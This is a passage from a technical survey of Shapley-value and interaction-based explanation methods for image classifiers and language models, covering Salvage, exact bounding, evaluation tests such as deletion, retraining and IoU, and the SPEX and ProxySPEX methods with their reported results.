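Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *Salvage*, object to fitting probabilities by least squares, since a sum of scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Their explainer gives each patch two values for each class, φ⁺ for when the patch is visible and φ⁻ for when it is hidden. It adds up the values that apply to a mask and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

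$$u(S) = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{+} + \sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr)$$

Training minimizes the difference between these probabilities and the classifier's own, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score of a patch is φ⁺ − φ⁻.

Salvage also uses its current scores to choose masks. If an object fills only a small part of the image, nearly all random masks may leave the prediction intact, or nearly all may destroy it. Salvage therefore finds the patches that seem important, then shows them in half of the masks and hides them in the other half.

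FastSHAP's proof of exactness depends on the squared error, so it doesn't apply to this loss. Training Salvage also requires a lot of computation upfront. With 64 images per step, 32 masks per image and about 18,000 steps, it uses some 37 million masked images. Under the earlier assumption that a 10% error takes n² runs, that many runs would be enough to sample scores for the 196 patches of about 960 images.

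### Why errors can go unnoticed

Large standard errors show when sampled scores are unreliable, but a learned explainer produces a clean map whether or not the map is right. Naouar and colleagues point out that the explainer and the classifier are separate models, so nothing guarantees that they agree, especially when the images differ from the training data. For example, an explainer trained on photographs might highlight the animal in a drawing, as it correctly did for photographs, even if the classifier is responding to the paper the animal is drawn on.

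Checking whether the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) takes only two model runs. But this can't detect credit given to the wrong feature, since scores of 3, 4 and −1 for the 7 have the same total as 4, 3 and −1. FastSHAP has an optional step that spreads any shortfall evenly over the features. Jethani and colleagues prove that this brings the scores closer to the true values, but it also makes the total always correct, so the check can no longer reveal errors.

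Salvage allows a different check, because its values also predict the class of the full image. If that prediction differs from the classifier's, something is wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right. Naouar and colleagues also suggest using the explainer as the classifier. Its explanations would then always be consistent with its predictions, but they would no longer explain the original network.

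### What each method needs for 50,176 pixels

The table gives the work per image after any training. For MMBS and integrated gradients, it uses Schut and colleagues' settings.

| Method | Passes per image | Converges to the network's Shapley values? | Scores 50,176 pixels separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 256 gradients | no | yes |
| MMBS, eight steps | 8,192 gradients | only if the step size also falls to 1 | yes |
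| GradCAM, HiResCAM | one forward, one backward | no | no, 49 positions in ResNet50 |
| ShapleyCAM | one forward, two backward | no | no, 49 positions in ResNet50 |
| DASP, ten sizes | about a million, at double cost | no | possible, but tested only up to 784 |
| QuadraSHAP | none through a neural network | exact, but only for suitable models | yes, but not for typical image networks |
| TN-SHAP | five billion through the surrogate, plus model runs to fit it | only if the surrogate is exact | impractical |
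| FastSHAP | one through the explainer | only with perfect training, on familiar images | no, 196 patches |
| Salvage | one through the explainer | no guarantee | no, patches |

For an ordinary image network, this leaves integrated gradients and MMBS as the practical ways to score every pixel separately. Both can be wrong without any visible sign, but sampling can check a few of their scores quickly. Under the earlier assumptions, checking an average pixel to within 10% would take about 100,000 model runs (two per random order), or 50 seconds. Checking twenty randomly chosen pixels would take 17 minutes, and sampling the whole image would take 15 days.

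## What do tests on convolutional image networks show?

The correct explanation for an image network's prediction is rarely known. When an image is divided into only a handful of superpixels, a program can run the network on every mask and measure an estimator's error directly. Thousands of pixels have too many possible masks for this, so most tests at that size use indirect measures of quality, such as how quickly the class score falls as the pixels ranked most important are removed.

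### Fourteen superpixels

An image divided into 14 superpixels has only 16,384 masks, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values. In one task of their ShapleyOG comparison, Rundel and colleagues used such images to explain ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, by keeping only the superpixels in each mask. They repeated the test 30 times, each time on a randomly chosen image.

The table shows each estimator's squared error as a percentage of the sum of the squared exact scores. The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to the hardest images.

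| Method | 256 model runs | 1,024 model runs | 4,096 model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.40% |
| SVARM | 5.5% | 0.96% | 0.13% |
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 4.5% | 0.77% | 0.14% |
| LeverageSHAP | 2.1% | 0.35% | 0.038% |
| OddSHAP | 0.82% | 0.036% | 0.00078% |
| RegressionMSR | 0.64% | 0.031% | 0.0012% |
| ShapleyOG | 0.18% | 0.0033% | 0.000017% |

Squaring makes the errors look smaller. Permutation sampling's squared error of 5.8% corresponds to an error of about 24%, and ShapleyOG's 0.18% to about 4%. The better sampling rules still clearly help on this network. ShapleyOG was more accurate after 256 runs than LeverageSHAP after 1,024. Part of LeverageSHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP probably comes from pairing, which KernelSHAP did not use here.

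The errors in the last column are unlikely to stay this small for larger inputs. With 14 features, 4,096 runs cover a quarter of all masks, so a flexible surrogate has little left to estimate.

ResNet18 also seems to be an unusually easy case for ShapleyOG. After 4,096 runs, ShapleyOG's squared error was 46 times lower than OddSHAP's on ResNet18, but only 1.8 times lower on a vision transformer with 16 patches. (A transformer is a different type of network that relates all patches of an image to each other.) On another transformer, RegressionMSR did as well as ShapleyOG.

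### Exact values for 64 blocks

Running the network on every mask becomes impractical soon after 14 features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) computed exact Shapley values for an MNIST digit divided into an 8 by 8 grid of blocks. Their method took 34 seconds, while running all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks at 2,000 a second would take about 290 million years.

It avoids listing the masks by handling large groups of them together. In each group, some features are visible, some are hidden and the rest are undecided. The program uses the network's weights to work out how low and how high the output can go over the whole group. For a single feature i, it proceeds as follows:

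1. Start with one group that contains every mask of the other features.
2. For each group, find a lower and an upper bound on the effect of revealing feature i.
3. Multiply these bounds by the group's share of the Shapley weights, and add up the results over all groups. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score.
4. Choose the groups that contribute most to the gap between the two bounds. Split each one on an undecided feature, with the masks that keep it on one side and the masks that hide it on the other. Then return to step 2.

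As a formula, with B for a group and Δ for the effect of revealing feature i,

$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B, \qquad \Lambda_B = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

where the lines below and above Δ mark its lower and upper bounds, s is the number of decided features in the group, and r is how many of those are visible. The weight Λ depends only on these two counts, so the program never has to add up the weights of individual masks.

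The first classifier of the 7 shows how this saves work. Revealing the bar adds 2 if the stroke is hidden and 6 if it is visible, whether or not the smudge is there. With both other pieces undecided, the effect lies between 2 and 6, and so does the score. Splitting on the stroke gives two groups, each with weight ½. The effect is 6 in one group and 2 in the other, so the program gets a score of 4 without splitting on the smudge. In a larger image, a group like this could have 50 undecided features and replace 10¹⁵ separate masks.

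### How the bounds pass through the network

To bound the output, the program treats a visible feature as 1, a hidden one as 0 and an undecided one as any value from 0 to 1. It then works out a range for each unit in the network. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2b − 3s + 1, where b and s stand for the bar and the stroke. If both are undecided, the unit's value lies between −2 and 3. If the layer then replaces negative values with zero, as layers in many image networks do, the range becomes 0 to 3, and the program passes it on to the next layer.

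Simple ranges quickly become too wide because they don't account for how units depend on each other. If two units both equal b and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the result is 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Boetius and colleagues reduce this problem with CROWN-IBP, which bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs. These functions keep b as a variable, so the two copies cancel. For a purely linear network, the upper and lower bounds are equal from the start, so the method finishes in the first round.

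In practice, the program bounds the output itself over groups of masks and uses the same groups for all 64 scores, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure for each feature.

### What happened on the MNIST digit

The network in this test has two convolutional layers and classifies 98.6% of test images correctly. Boetius and colleagues explained its score for "4" on an image of a 2, with hidden blocks set to zero. After 25 seconds the bounds showed a pattern of important blocks, and after 34 seconds the bounds met. By then the program had run 512 rounds, splitting up to 4,096 groups in each, so it had created at most about four million groups.

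The calculation could finish early because the output was constant over many large groups of masks. The choice of image and baseline probably helped. MNIST digits fill roughly the middle 20 by 20 pixels, so most of the 28 blocks along the edge are likely to be blank. If zero stands for black, as in the original files, hiding a blank block doesn't change the image. But blank edge blocks can't be the whole explanation, because the 36 inner blocks alone have 69 billion masks, which would still take about a year to run.

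The number of features does not reliably predict whether the method will work. On networks for tabular data, Boetius and colleagues obtained exact values for up to 25 features in about five minutes. With 60 features, they bounded every score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but did not reach 1% within ten minutes. The 10% bounds are rough, since the average score with 60 features is typically about 2% of the output. They obtained no tight bounds on three other tables, which had 28, 56 and 58 features.

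The width of the first bounds is a better guide. On the tabular networks, it correlated strongly with the number of groups needed later. Someone with a larger image network could calculate those bounds first and give up early if they are very wide. For other images, including CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, Boetius and colleagues again grouped the pixels and allowed up to two hours for each colour image. None of these experiments scored individual pixels.

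Sampling would be much faster if an approximate answer were enough. Under the earlier illustration's assumptions, it would take 4,096 model runs, or two seconds, to estimate scores for 64 features with a 10% error. Exact values are mainly useful for checking such estimates. Boetius and colleagues did this on tabular networks, where LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the accuracy of tree-based RegressionMSR varied widely between datasets. They didn't repeat the comparison on the MNIST digit, so the 64 exact scores don't show how accurate any estimator is on that network.

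### From patches to single pixels

Learned explainers such as FastSHAP and Salvage are harder to check against exact values. FastSHAP uses 196 image patches, which can be masked in about 10⁵⁹ ways, far too many to list.

A long sampling run can replace exact values. Under the same assumptions as before, estimating the scores of 196 patches to within 10% takes 19 seconds, and to within 1% takes about half an hour. Half an hour is slow for everyday use but practical for checking an explainer on a few dozen images.

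Schut and colleagues' comparison of MMBS with sampled Shapley values, described in the previous section, was a check of this kind on 784 individual pixels. But the sampled values have errors of their own, so the comparison can't detect differences smaller than those errors.

### Deletion and insertion curves

On full-size photographs, a common test is to delete pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and record how the class score falls. A good explanation should make it fall quickly. The insertion test starts from the baseline and reveals pixels in the same order, so the class score should rise quickly. Rashid and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it:

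$$\text{insertion} = \int_0^1 v(S_q)\,dq, \qquad \text{deletion} = \int_0^1 v(N \setminus S_q)\,dq$$

Here S_q contains the highest-scoring fraction q of the pixels. A large insertion area and a small deletion area are good results.

Both tests use only how the scores rank the pixels. For the first classifier of the 7, scores of 400, 3 and −1 would give the same curves as the correct scores of 4, 3 and −1. The tests therefore can't measure how accurate the scores are.

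They don't always favour the correct order either. For example, a face detector might add 10 to its output if at least one eye is visible and 6 if the mouth is visible. The eyes share their 10 equally, so the exact Shapley values are 5 for each eye and 6 for the mouth. The table compares the correct order, with the mouth first, to a wrong one.

| Order | Output while inserting | Output while deleting |
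|---|---|---|
| Mouth, left eye, right eye (exact) | 0, 6, 16, 16 | 16, 10, 10, 0 |
| Left eye, mouth, right eye (wrong) | 0, 10, 16, 16 | 16, 16, 10, 0 |

The wrong order gives the better insertion curve because one eye is enough to gain the full 10. The exact order gives the better deletion curve because removing only one eye has no effect. Real images contain a lot of duplicated evidence, so an explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other even if its scores are correct.

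Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on ResNet50 depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. If the test replaces them with grey, methods that used the same grey to calculate their scores have an advantage over gradient methods, which may not have used any partly grey images.

### Retraining after removal

A network may behave strangely on an image with many pixels greyed out simply because its training set contained no such images. Retraining tests try to remove this problem by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in every training image with a fixed colour, training a new network on the altered images and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the replaced pixels must have carried useful information.

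But the new network can rely on different features from the one being explained. Suppose every picture of a ship carries the same watermark in two corners, and the original network looks only at the left one. A correct explanation marks the left corner. A new network trained without that corner learns to use the right one and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears to have failed.

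The shape of the holes can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation traces a handwritten 7 perfectly, removing the pixels it marks leaves a hole in the shape of a 7. A new network can learn to recognize the digit from that hole, and its accuracy will then stay high because the explanation was good.

Ignoring the sign of the scores causes a further distortion. Suppose the bar of a 7 scores 4, and a smudge that makes the digit look like a 2 scores −5. If the test ranks pixels by absolute value, it removes the smudge first. The new network then trains on cleaner 7s and may become more accurate, so the test would mark down a correct explanation. If the test keeps the sign, it removes the bar first and the smudge last. A fairer test would remove pixels with positive and negative scores separately and report both results.

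The treatment of signs can affect other tests too. Rashid and colleagues used absolute values for two of the gradient methods in their comparison because these gave better results than the signed scores. This choice favors the competing methods, but it also makes each result depend partly on how the researchers processed the scores.

Retraining is also slow for any method that relies on sampling, because retraining requires explanations for the whole training set. In the earlier illustration, computing pixel scores for one MNIST digit takes about five minutes. At that rate, explaining all 60,000 training images would take about seven months before the first new network could start training.

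### Overlap with marked objects

Some datasets come with outlines of the objects in each photograph, so researchers can check whether the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the outline. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that these pixels and the object share by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two don't overlap. If both are the same size and half of each overlaps the other, the IoU is one-third.

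The number of highlighted pixels depends on the threshold the researcher sets between high and low scores. Rashid and colleagues report both the average IoU over all possible thresholds and the highest IoU. The highest value overstates how well the method works, because finding the best threshold for an image requires knowing the outline that the method is supposed to find.

The more serious problem is that a network may classify an image using pixels outside the object. If it identifies ships by the water around them, a correct explanation highlights the water and gets a lower IoU than a map that wrongly highlights the ship. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network's evidence may differ from the outline, but argue that this does not bias the comparison because all methods face the same conditions.

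That argument is incomplete because ShapBPT builds its regions from colour differences, so they tend to follow the edges of objects before the network has classified any masked images. This gives ShapBPT an advantage on any test based on outlines, even when the outlines don't affect the network's prediction.

Rashid and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this problem. They replaced the network with an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the object's outline is the correct explanation by construction. Each pixel on the object has an exact Shapley value of 1 divided by the number of object pixels, and every other pixel has a value of 0.

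This makes it possible to measure errors at any image size. If ShapBPT leaves a region undivided and half of it lies on the object, every pixel in that region gets half the score of a true object pixel. But the artificial model has no interactions, which makes it the easiest kind to explain, so good results on it don't show that a method can handle the interactions in a convolutional network.

### ShapBPT and O-Shap on photographs

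In the main ShapBPT experiment, Rashid and colleagues explained ResNet50's predictions on 574 photographs from ImageNet-S50, a set with object outlines for 50 classes. The baseline was uniform grey. They gave ShapBPT 100, 500 or 1,000 model runs per image and compared it with LIME, SHAP's PartitionExplainer and several gradient methods. They also ran tests on an object detector, a network that recognises facial features and a system that detects defects in hazelnuts, and on two transformers.

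ShapBPT did better than PartitionExplainer and the other methods on the insertion, deletion and overlap tests, averaged over all seven experiments, including the artificial model. It surpassed most competitors with only 100 runs. The comparison with PartitionExplainer is the most informative because both methods compute Owen values and differ mainly in how they divide the image. It suggests that dividing the image by colour locates the relevant object in fewer runs than dividing it into rectangles.

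The comparison with LIME is less clear. Rashid and colleagues used one segment for every five model runs, so LIME had to estimate 200 scores from 1,000 runs. Five runs per segment is few for a regression, which may explain some of the noise they saw in LIME's maps.

In the user study mentioned earlier, participants ranked ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, compared with 33% for GradCAM, 10% for LIME and 6% for PartitionExplainer.

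Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on the same dataset, also with ResNet50, after resizing the images to 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives three of their measures of agreement with the marked objects and the time per image. Higher is better in the first three rows.

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | RISE | Integrated gradients | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total score on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.265 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
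| Mean IoU | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.338 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.373 | 0.365 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 5.80 | 1.25 | 2.52 |

O-Shap leads clearly on IoU, but its lead in the first row is only 0.003, and SHAP is well ahead on boxes. All three measures compare the map with the position of the same object, yet the best method depends on the measure. An IoU of 0.338 is modest, since a map would score about that if it highlighted an area as large as the object and half of that area fell outside the object.

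Whatever settings Zhou and colleagues used, the values in the SHAP column can't be accurate Shapley values for individual pixels. At 2,000 runs a second, the model can run about 7,300 times in 3.65 seconds, but a single random order over 50,176 pixels would take nearly seven times as many runs. The table therefore doesn't show that O-Shap is better than accurate Shapley values would be.

Zhou and colleagues' timings also don't support their claim that SHAP's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels. When they enlarged the images from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, a 64-fold increase in pixels, SHAP's time rose only 2.6-fold, from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds. O-Shap's time rose 5.1-fold, from 0.62 to 3.19 seconds. O-Shap was faster at both sizes, but its lead narrowed as the images grew.

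### Where measured accuracy ends

The next table puts the tests in order of size. The last column shows what the researchers compared the scores with.

| Features | Network and images | Baseline and effort | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 superpixels | ResNet18 (Rundel and colleagues) | hidden superpixels removed, 256 to 8,192 runs | exact Shapley values |
| 64 blocks | small network, MNIST (Boetius and colleagues) | zero, 34 seconds of bounding | exact values, but no estimator tested |
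| 784 pixels | small network, 28 × 28 images (Schut and colleagues) | fixed baseline, eight or more steps per order | sampled Shapley values |
| photographs in adaptive regions | ResNet50, ImageNet-S50 (Rashid and colleagues) | grey, 100 to 1,000 runs | insertion, deletion, outlines, human preference |
| 50,176 pixels in regions | ResNet50, ImageNet-S50 (Zhou and colleagues) | average value, 2.5 seconds | outlines and boxes |

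The tests therefore measure estimator error against exact values for at most 14 features, and check individual pixels for at most 784. None of them compares scores for 1,000 to 10,000 individual input pixels of a convolutional network with exact values. The tests on full-size photographs assess speed and plausibility. They check whether a map appears quickly, covers the right object, puts influential pixels first and makes sense to people.

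Some of the missing tests are feasible. Under the earlier assumptions, computing a sampled reference for a 32 by 32 image (1,024 pixels) takes nine minutes for a 10% error and 15 hours for a 1% error. One machine could compute references with 1% error for 30 such images in under three weeks. For 30 images of 10,000 pixels each, it would need nearly five years, though 100 machines could finish in less than three weeks.

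## Can an explanation include joint effects of features?

The two classifiers of the 7 had the same Shapley values, although only the first had an interaction. The table compares three models of an image with only two features.

| Model | Neither visible | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
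| Needs either feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Adds the two up | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |

These models have identical Shapley values, but hiding one feature of the full image lowers the output to 0 in the first model, leaves it unchanged in the second and halves it in the third.

The last column tells them apart. For features i and j, with the features in S already visible, Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, define the interaction as

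$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

A positive value means the features do more together than separately, and a negative value means they partly duplicate each other. For example, Kolpaczki and colleagues cut a photograph of two Labradors into 16 patches. Every patch had a positive score. The scores for pairs showed that patches with different parts of a face, such as eyes and mouth, reinforced each other, while two patches with eyes were partly redundant.

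Joint effects can also help to find the cause of an error. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, gave the language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP blamed the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing them with words like "tram" made little difference. An interaction method pointed to a group of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four nearly eliminated the error. (Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would be a useful further test, since those two words might be enough.)

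### Counting the interactions

The definition extends to groups of any size. With all other features hidden, the interaction of a group T is

$$m(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} m(T)$$

The second formula rebuilds the output for every mask, so a complete list of interactions is the value function in another form, with just as many entries.

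The next table counts the groups for 10,000 features. The times assume one new model run per group at 2,000 runs a second.

| Group size | Number of groups | Time to measure them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49,995,000 | 7 hours |
| 3 | 167 billion | 2.6 years |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 6,600 years |
| Any size | a number with 3,011 digits | – |

All the pairs can be run in seven hours, but these runs show only what two pixels do together in an otherwise blank image. Their interaction may be quite different when other pixels are visible, and every new background takes another set of runs. The result would also be too long for anyone to read, since at one pair a second it would take 19 months without a break.

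Researchers also have no single agreed way to average a pair's interaction over backgrounds. For the earlier classifier, which outputs 1 only if all three features are visible, each pair's interaction is 0 if the third feature stays hidden, ½ under the Shapley interaction index and ⅓ under the Shapley–Taylor index. Anyone who reports interactions therefore has to name the index as well as the baseline.

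### The Fourier representation

A shorter list is possible if only a few interactions matter. Two methods that look for such a list, SPEX and ProxySPEX, write the value function in the Fourier basis for on-off inputs, which OddSHAP also uses:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T), \qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S)$$

For the model that needs both features, only the full mask has a non-zero output, so each coefficient is ¼ or −¼. For the first feature alone, the full mask keeps one member of the group, an odd number, so the sign is negative. For the pair it keeps two, an even number, so the sign is positive. The other two models work the same way:

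| Model | F(none) | F(first) | F(second) | F(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |
| Needs either feature | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Adds the two up | ½ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |

The single-feature terms are identical, and the pair term separates the models. Kang and colleagues show how to compute Shapley values from the coefficients:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

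Here this gives ½ every time. The pair term drops out because the group has an even number of members.

Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, so small errors in the outputs stay small. By contrast, m(T) for a group of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so their errors can build up. Kang and colleagues say an earlier method based on m(T) failed in practice for this reason.

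The Fourier basis also makes it easy to calculate the error from shortening the list. If a surrogate keeps some terms with their correct coefficients, its average squared error over all masks is the sum of the squares of the missing coefficients. R², the usual measure of accuracy, is one minus this error divided by the variance of the output. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always predicts the average. For the model that needs both features, the variance is the sum of three equal squares, and leaving out the pair term loses one of them, so R² is ⅔.

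### SPEX: recovering the terms from designed masks

SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that the large ones belong to small groups. It then designs masks so that a limited number of runs can locate those groups:

1. Choose eight random sets of features. For each of the 256 ways to select some of these sets, make a mask that keeps the features belonging to an odd number of the selected sets. A small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs sorts all 2ⁿ terms into 256 bins and gives the total of each bin.
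2. Flip one fixed set of features in every mask, from visible to hidden or back, and run the 256 masks again. A term changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its features. Repeat this with other flipped sets.
3. Look for bins dominated by one large term, and use its sign changes to work out which features it contains. For example, the term for the bar and stroke of the 7 changes sign if the program flips the bar alone, but not if it flips both or only the smudge.
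4. Do all this for three different choices of the eight random sets. Two terms that share a bin in one choice will probably be in separate bins in another. Once the program has identified a term, it subtracts it everywhere, which may expose further terms.

Flipping features one at a time would take n repetitions. SPEX instead flips sets of features, chosen using an error-correcting code like those used to recover messages from noisy signals. For 974 to 1,992 features, 55 flipped sets are enough, which makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 masks. By the same formula, 10,000 features would need 54,528 masks, or 27 seconds of model runs.

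This takes little compute because of the sparsity assumption. With 768 bins in total, SPEX can't recover a separate term for each of 10,000 pixels or each pair of pixels, so most pixels would have no term. Using 13 random sets instead of eight would give 24,576 bins, enough for every pixel and some groups, and would take 1.7 million runs, or 15 minutes. No number of random sets would give enough bins for all 50 million pairs with a reasonable amount of compute.

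### ProxySPEX: reading the terms from trees

ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it also assumes that important groups contain smaller important groups. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) checked this in *ProxySPEX* on a text task and an image-captioning task. For each large term, they removed one feature at a time from its group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms.

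The method runs the model on random masks, each keeping about half the features, and fits decision trees to the outputs. For the model that needs both features, a tree can split first on whether the first feature is visible and then, if it is, on whether the second is. The method then computes coefficients from the leaves up. At each split, it takes half the sum of the two sides' coefficients for groups without the splitting feature, and half their difference for groups with it. For this example, the result is exactly the four coefficients in the table. The method keeps only the largest terms, and about 200 were enough in both tasks.

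Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks. For 10,000 features, that would be 266,000 to 1.1 million masks, or about two to nine minutes of model runs. SPEX's formula gives fewer masks with eight random sets, but SPEX may need many more bins to reach the same accuracy.

Trees fit a group's joint effect poorly when smaller parts of the group have no effect of their own. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is visible. Revealing either feature alone doesn't change the output on average, so splitting on it first doesn't improve the tree's fit. In Butler and colleagues' simulations, trees did poorly on functions made of ten random groups of five features and no smaller groups.

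### Results for text and tables

Most of the evidence on large inputs comes from language models. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, with words as features, and on two question-answering tasks. They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text. The table compares SPEX with three methods that give one score per feature. One of these uses Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all masks with equal weight.

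| Task and features | Terms found by SPEX | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

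SPEX is ahead in every row, so interactions clearly matter for these models. The comparison with SHAP means little, though, because random masks of a long text nearly always keep about half the words, while SHAP gives most weight to masks that keep or hide very few words. Banzhaf values are a fairer comparison because they come from the additive surrogate that best fits random masks.

On short texts, a regression on every pair of features did about as well as SPEX. With 32 to 63 features, the regression scored 0.90 and SPEX 0.93 on reviews, while on questions about several articles the regression scored 0.59 and SPEX 0.57. But SPEX, unlike the regression, still runs when there are too many pairs to list.

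Its accuracy and the number of terms it finds both fall as the reviews get longer. A likely explanation is that many small terms add noise to every bin and make the larger terms harder to identify, since long reviews probably don't have fewer interactions than short ones. Even so, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that interactions in language models are highly sparse.

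ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy on reviews of 256 to 512 words with about a tenth of the runs. It also beat LASSO, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero, by about 15% to 25% on average across four tasks. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, while LASSO stopped improving.

The newest method, ProxySHAP, computes interaction scores directly from the trees without using Fourier terms. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) found that it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP across 54 datasets. The largest had 1,776 table columns, but the model explained there was itself made of trees, which favours a tree surrogate and also made exact values available for comparison.

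ProxySHAP can correct for the trees' errors using the same idea as RegressionMSR. For groups of k ≥ 2 features, the variance of this correction grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. With n = 10,000 features and groups of three, the correction would need far more than 100 million masks. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. Without it, the estimates aren't guaranteed to converge to the model's true interactions as the number of masks grows.

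### Results for images

The image tests are much smaller. Both Kolpaczki and colleagues and Thies and colleagues compared estimates with exact interactions on ResNet18, a convolutional network, using 14 superpixels. Thies and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on image transformers with up to 25 patches.

Larger tests used models that process images and text together. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to one photograph, which a model described as a dog playing with a basketball, and cut it into 48 patches. The patches with the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words each, and it again needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. On a similar task with 60 to 72 features, Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP did better without its correction, which also took about ten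 times as long.

In one experiment with ProxySPEX, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each "model run" used a network trained on half of them. The experiment looked for training images that jointly affected a prediction, so it did not test interactions between parts of an input, such as 50,000 pixels.

### When many small interactions matter

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. Suppose that 100 large terms account for 60% of the variance in a model's output over random masks, and that all 50 million pairs of 10,000 pixels share the other 40% equally. A surrogate with the 100 large terms has an R² of 0.60. Adding 1,000 of the pairs with perfect coefficients raises the R² by only 0.000008, so no short list of terms can describe this model well.

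Individual pixels may well behave like this, since a single pixel rarely matters much by itself. Sparsity is more plausible for words or large image patches, which often carry meaning on their own.

A user can test the assumption by holding back 1,000 random masks, which take half a second to run, and measuring R² on them. If R² is low and stays low as the program adds masks and terms, the list is missing something, possibly many small interactions or a few large ones that the method can't find. Trying both SPEX and ProxySPEX may help tell these apart, because SPEX doesn't require the smaller groups within an interaction to matter.

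A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss a large joint effect. Suppose one pixel adds 1 to the output, and ten others add another 1 only when all ten are visible. A random mask shows all ten only once in 1,024 times. A surrogate that ignores those ten pixels has an R² of 0.996, although it misses half of the difference between the baseline and the full image. Running the model once on the full image reveals the error, since the output is 2 and the surrogate predicts about 1. Held-out masks that hide only a few pixels would help catch similar errors close to the image being explained.

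## How large can an input be if the explanation must be proved?

Testing a surrogate on extra masks can reveal a missed joint effect, but only a proof can rule one out. The proofs in this section establish that a subset of features is sufficient to determine the prediction, and they don't score features.

### Sufficient within a distance ε

In the first section's example, a hidden piece of the 7 could only turn black. Research on proofs for neural networks usually lets each free pixel take any value within a small distance ε of its original value. Let x be the image, y its predicted class and S the set of features that stay fixed. S is sufficient if

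$$[f(x')]_y > [f(x')]_j \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

and for every image x′ that equals x on S and differs from it by at most ε in each of the other features. As before, S is minimal if none of its features can be freed.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses tiny distances, with ε = 0.01 for MNIST digits and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the MNIST distance is two or three of the 255 steps between black and white, too little to see. The CIFAR-10 distance is less than one step, so an ordinary image file couldn't store the change. The paper uses a smaller distance for CIFAR-10 because its network's predictions change too easily at larger ones.

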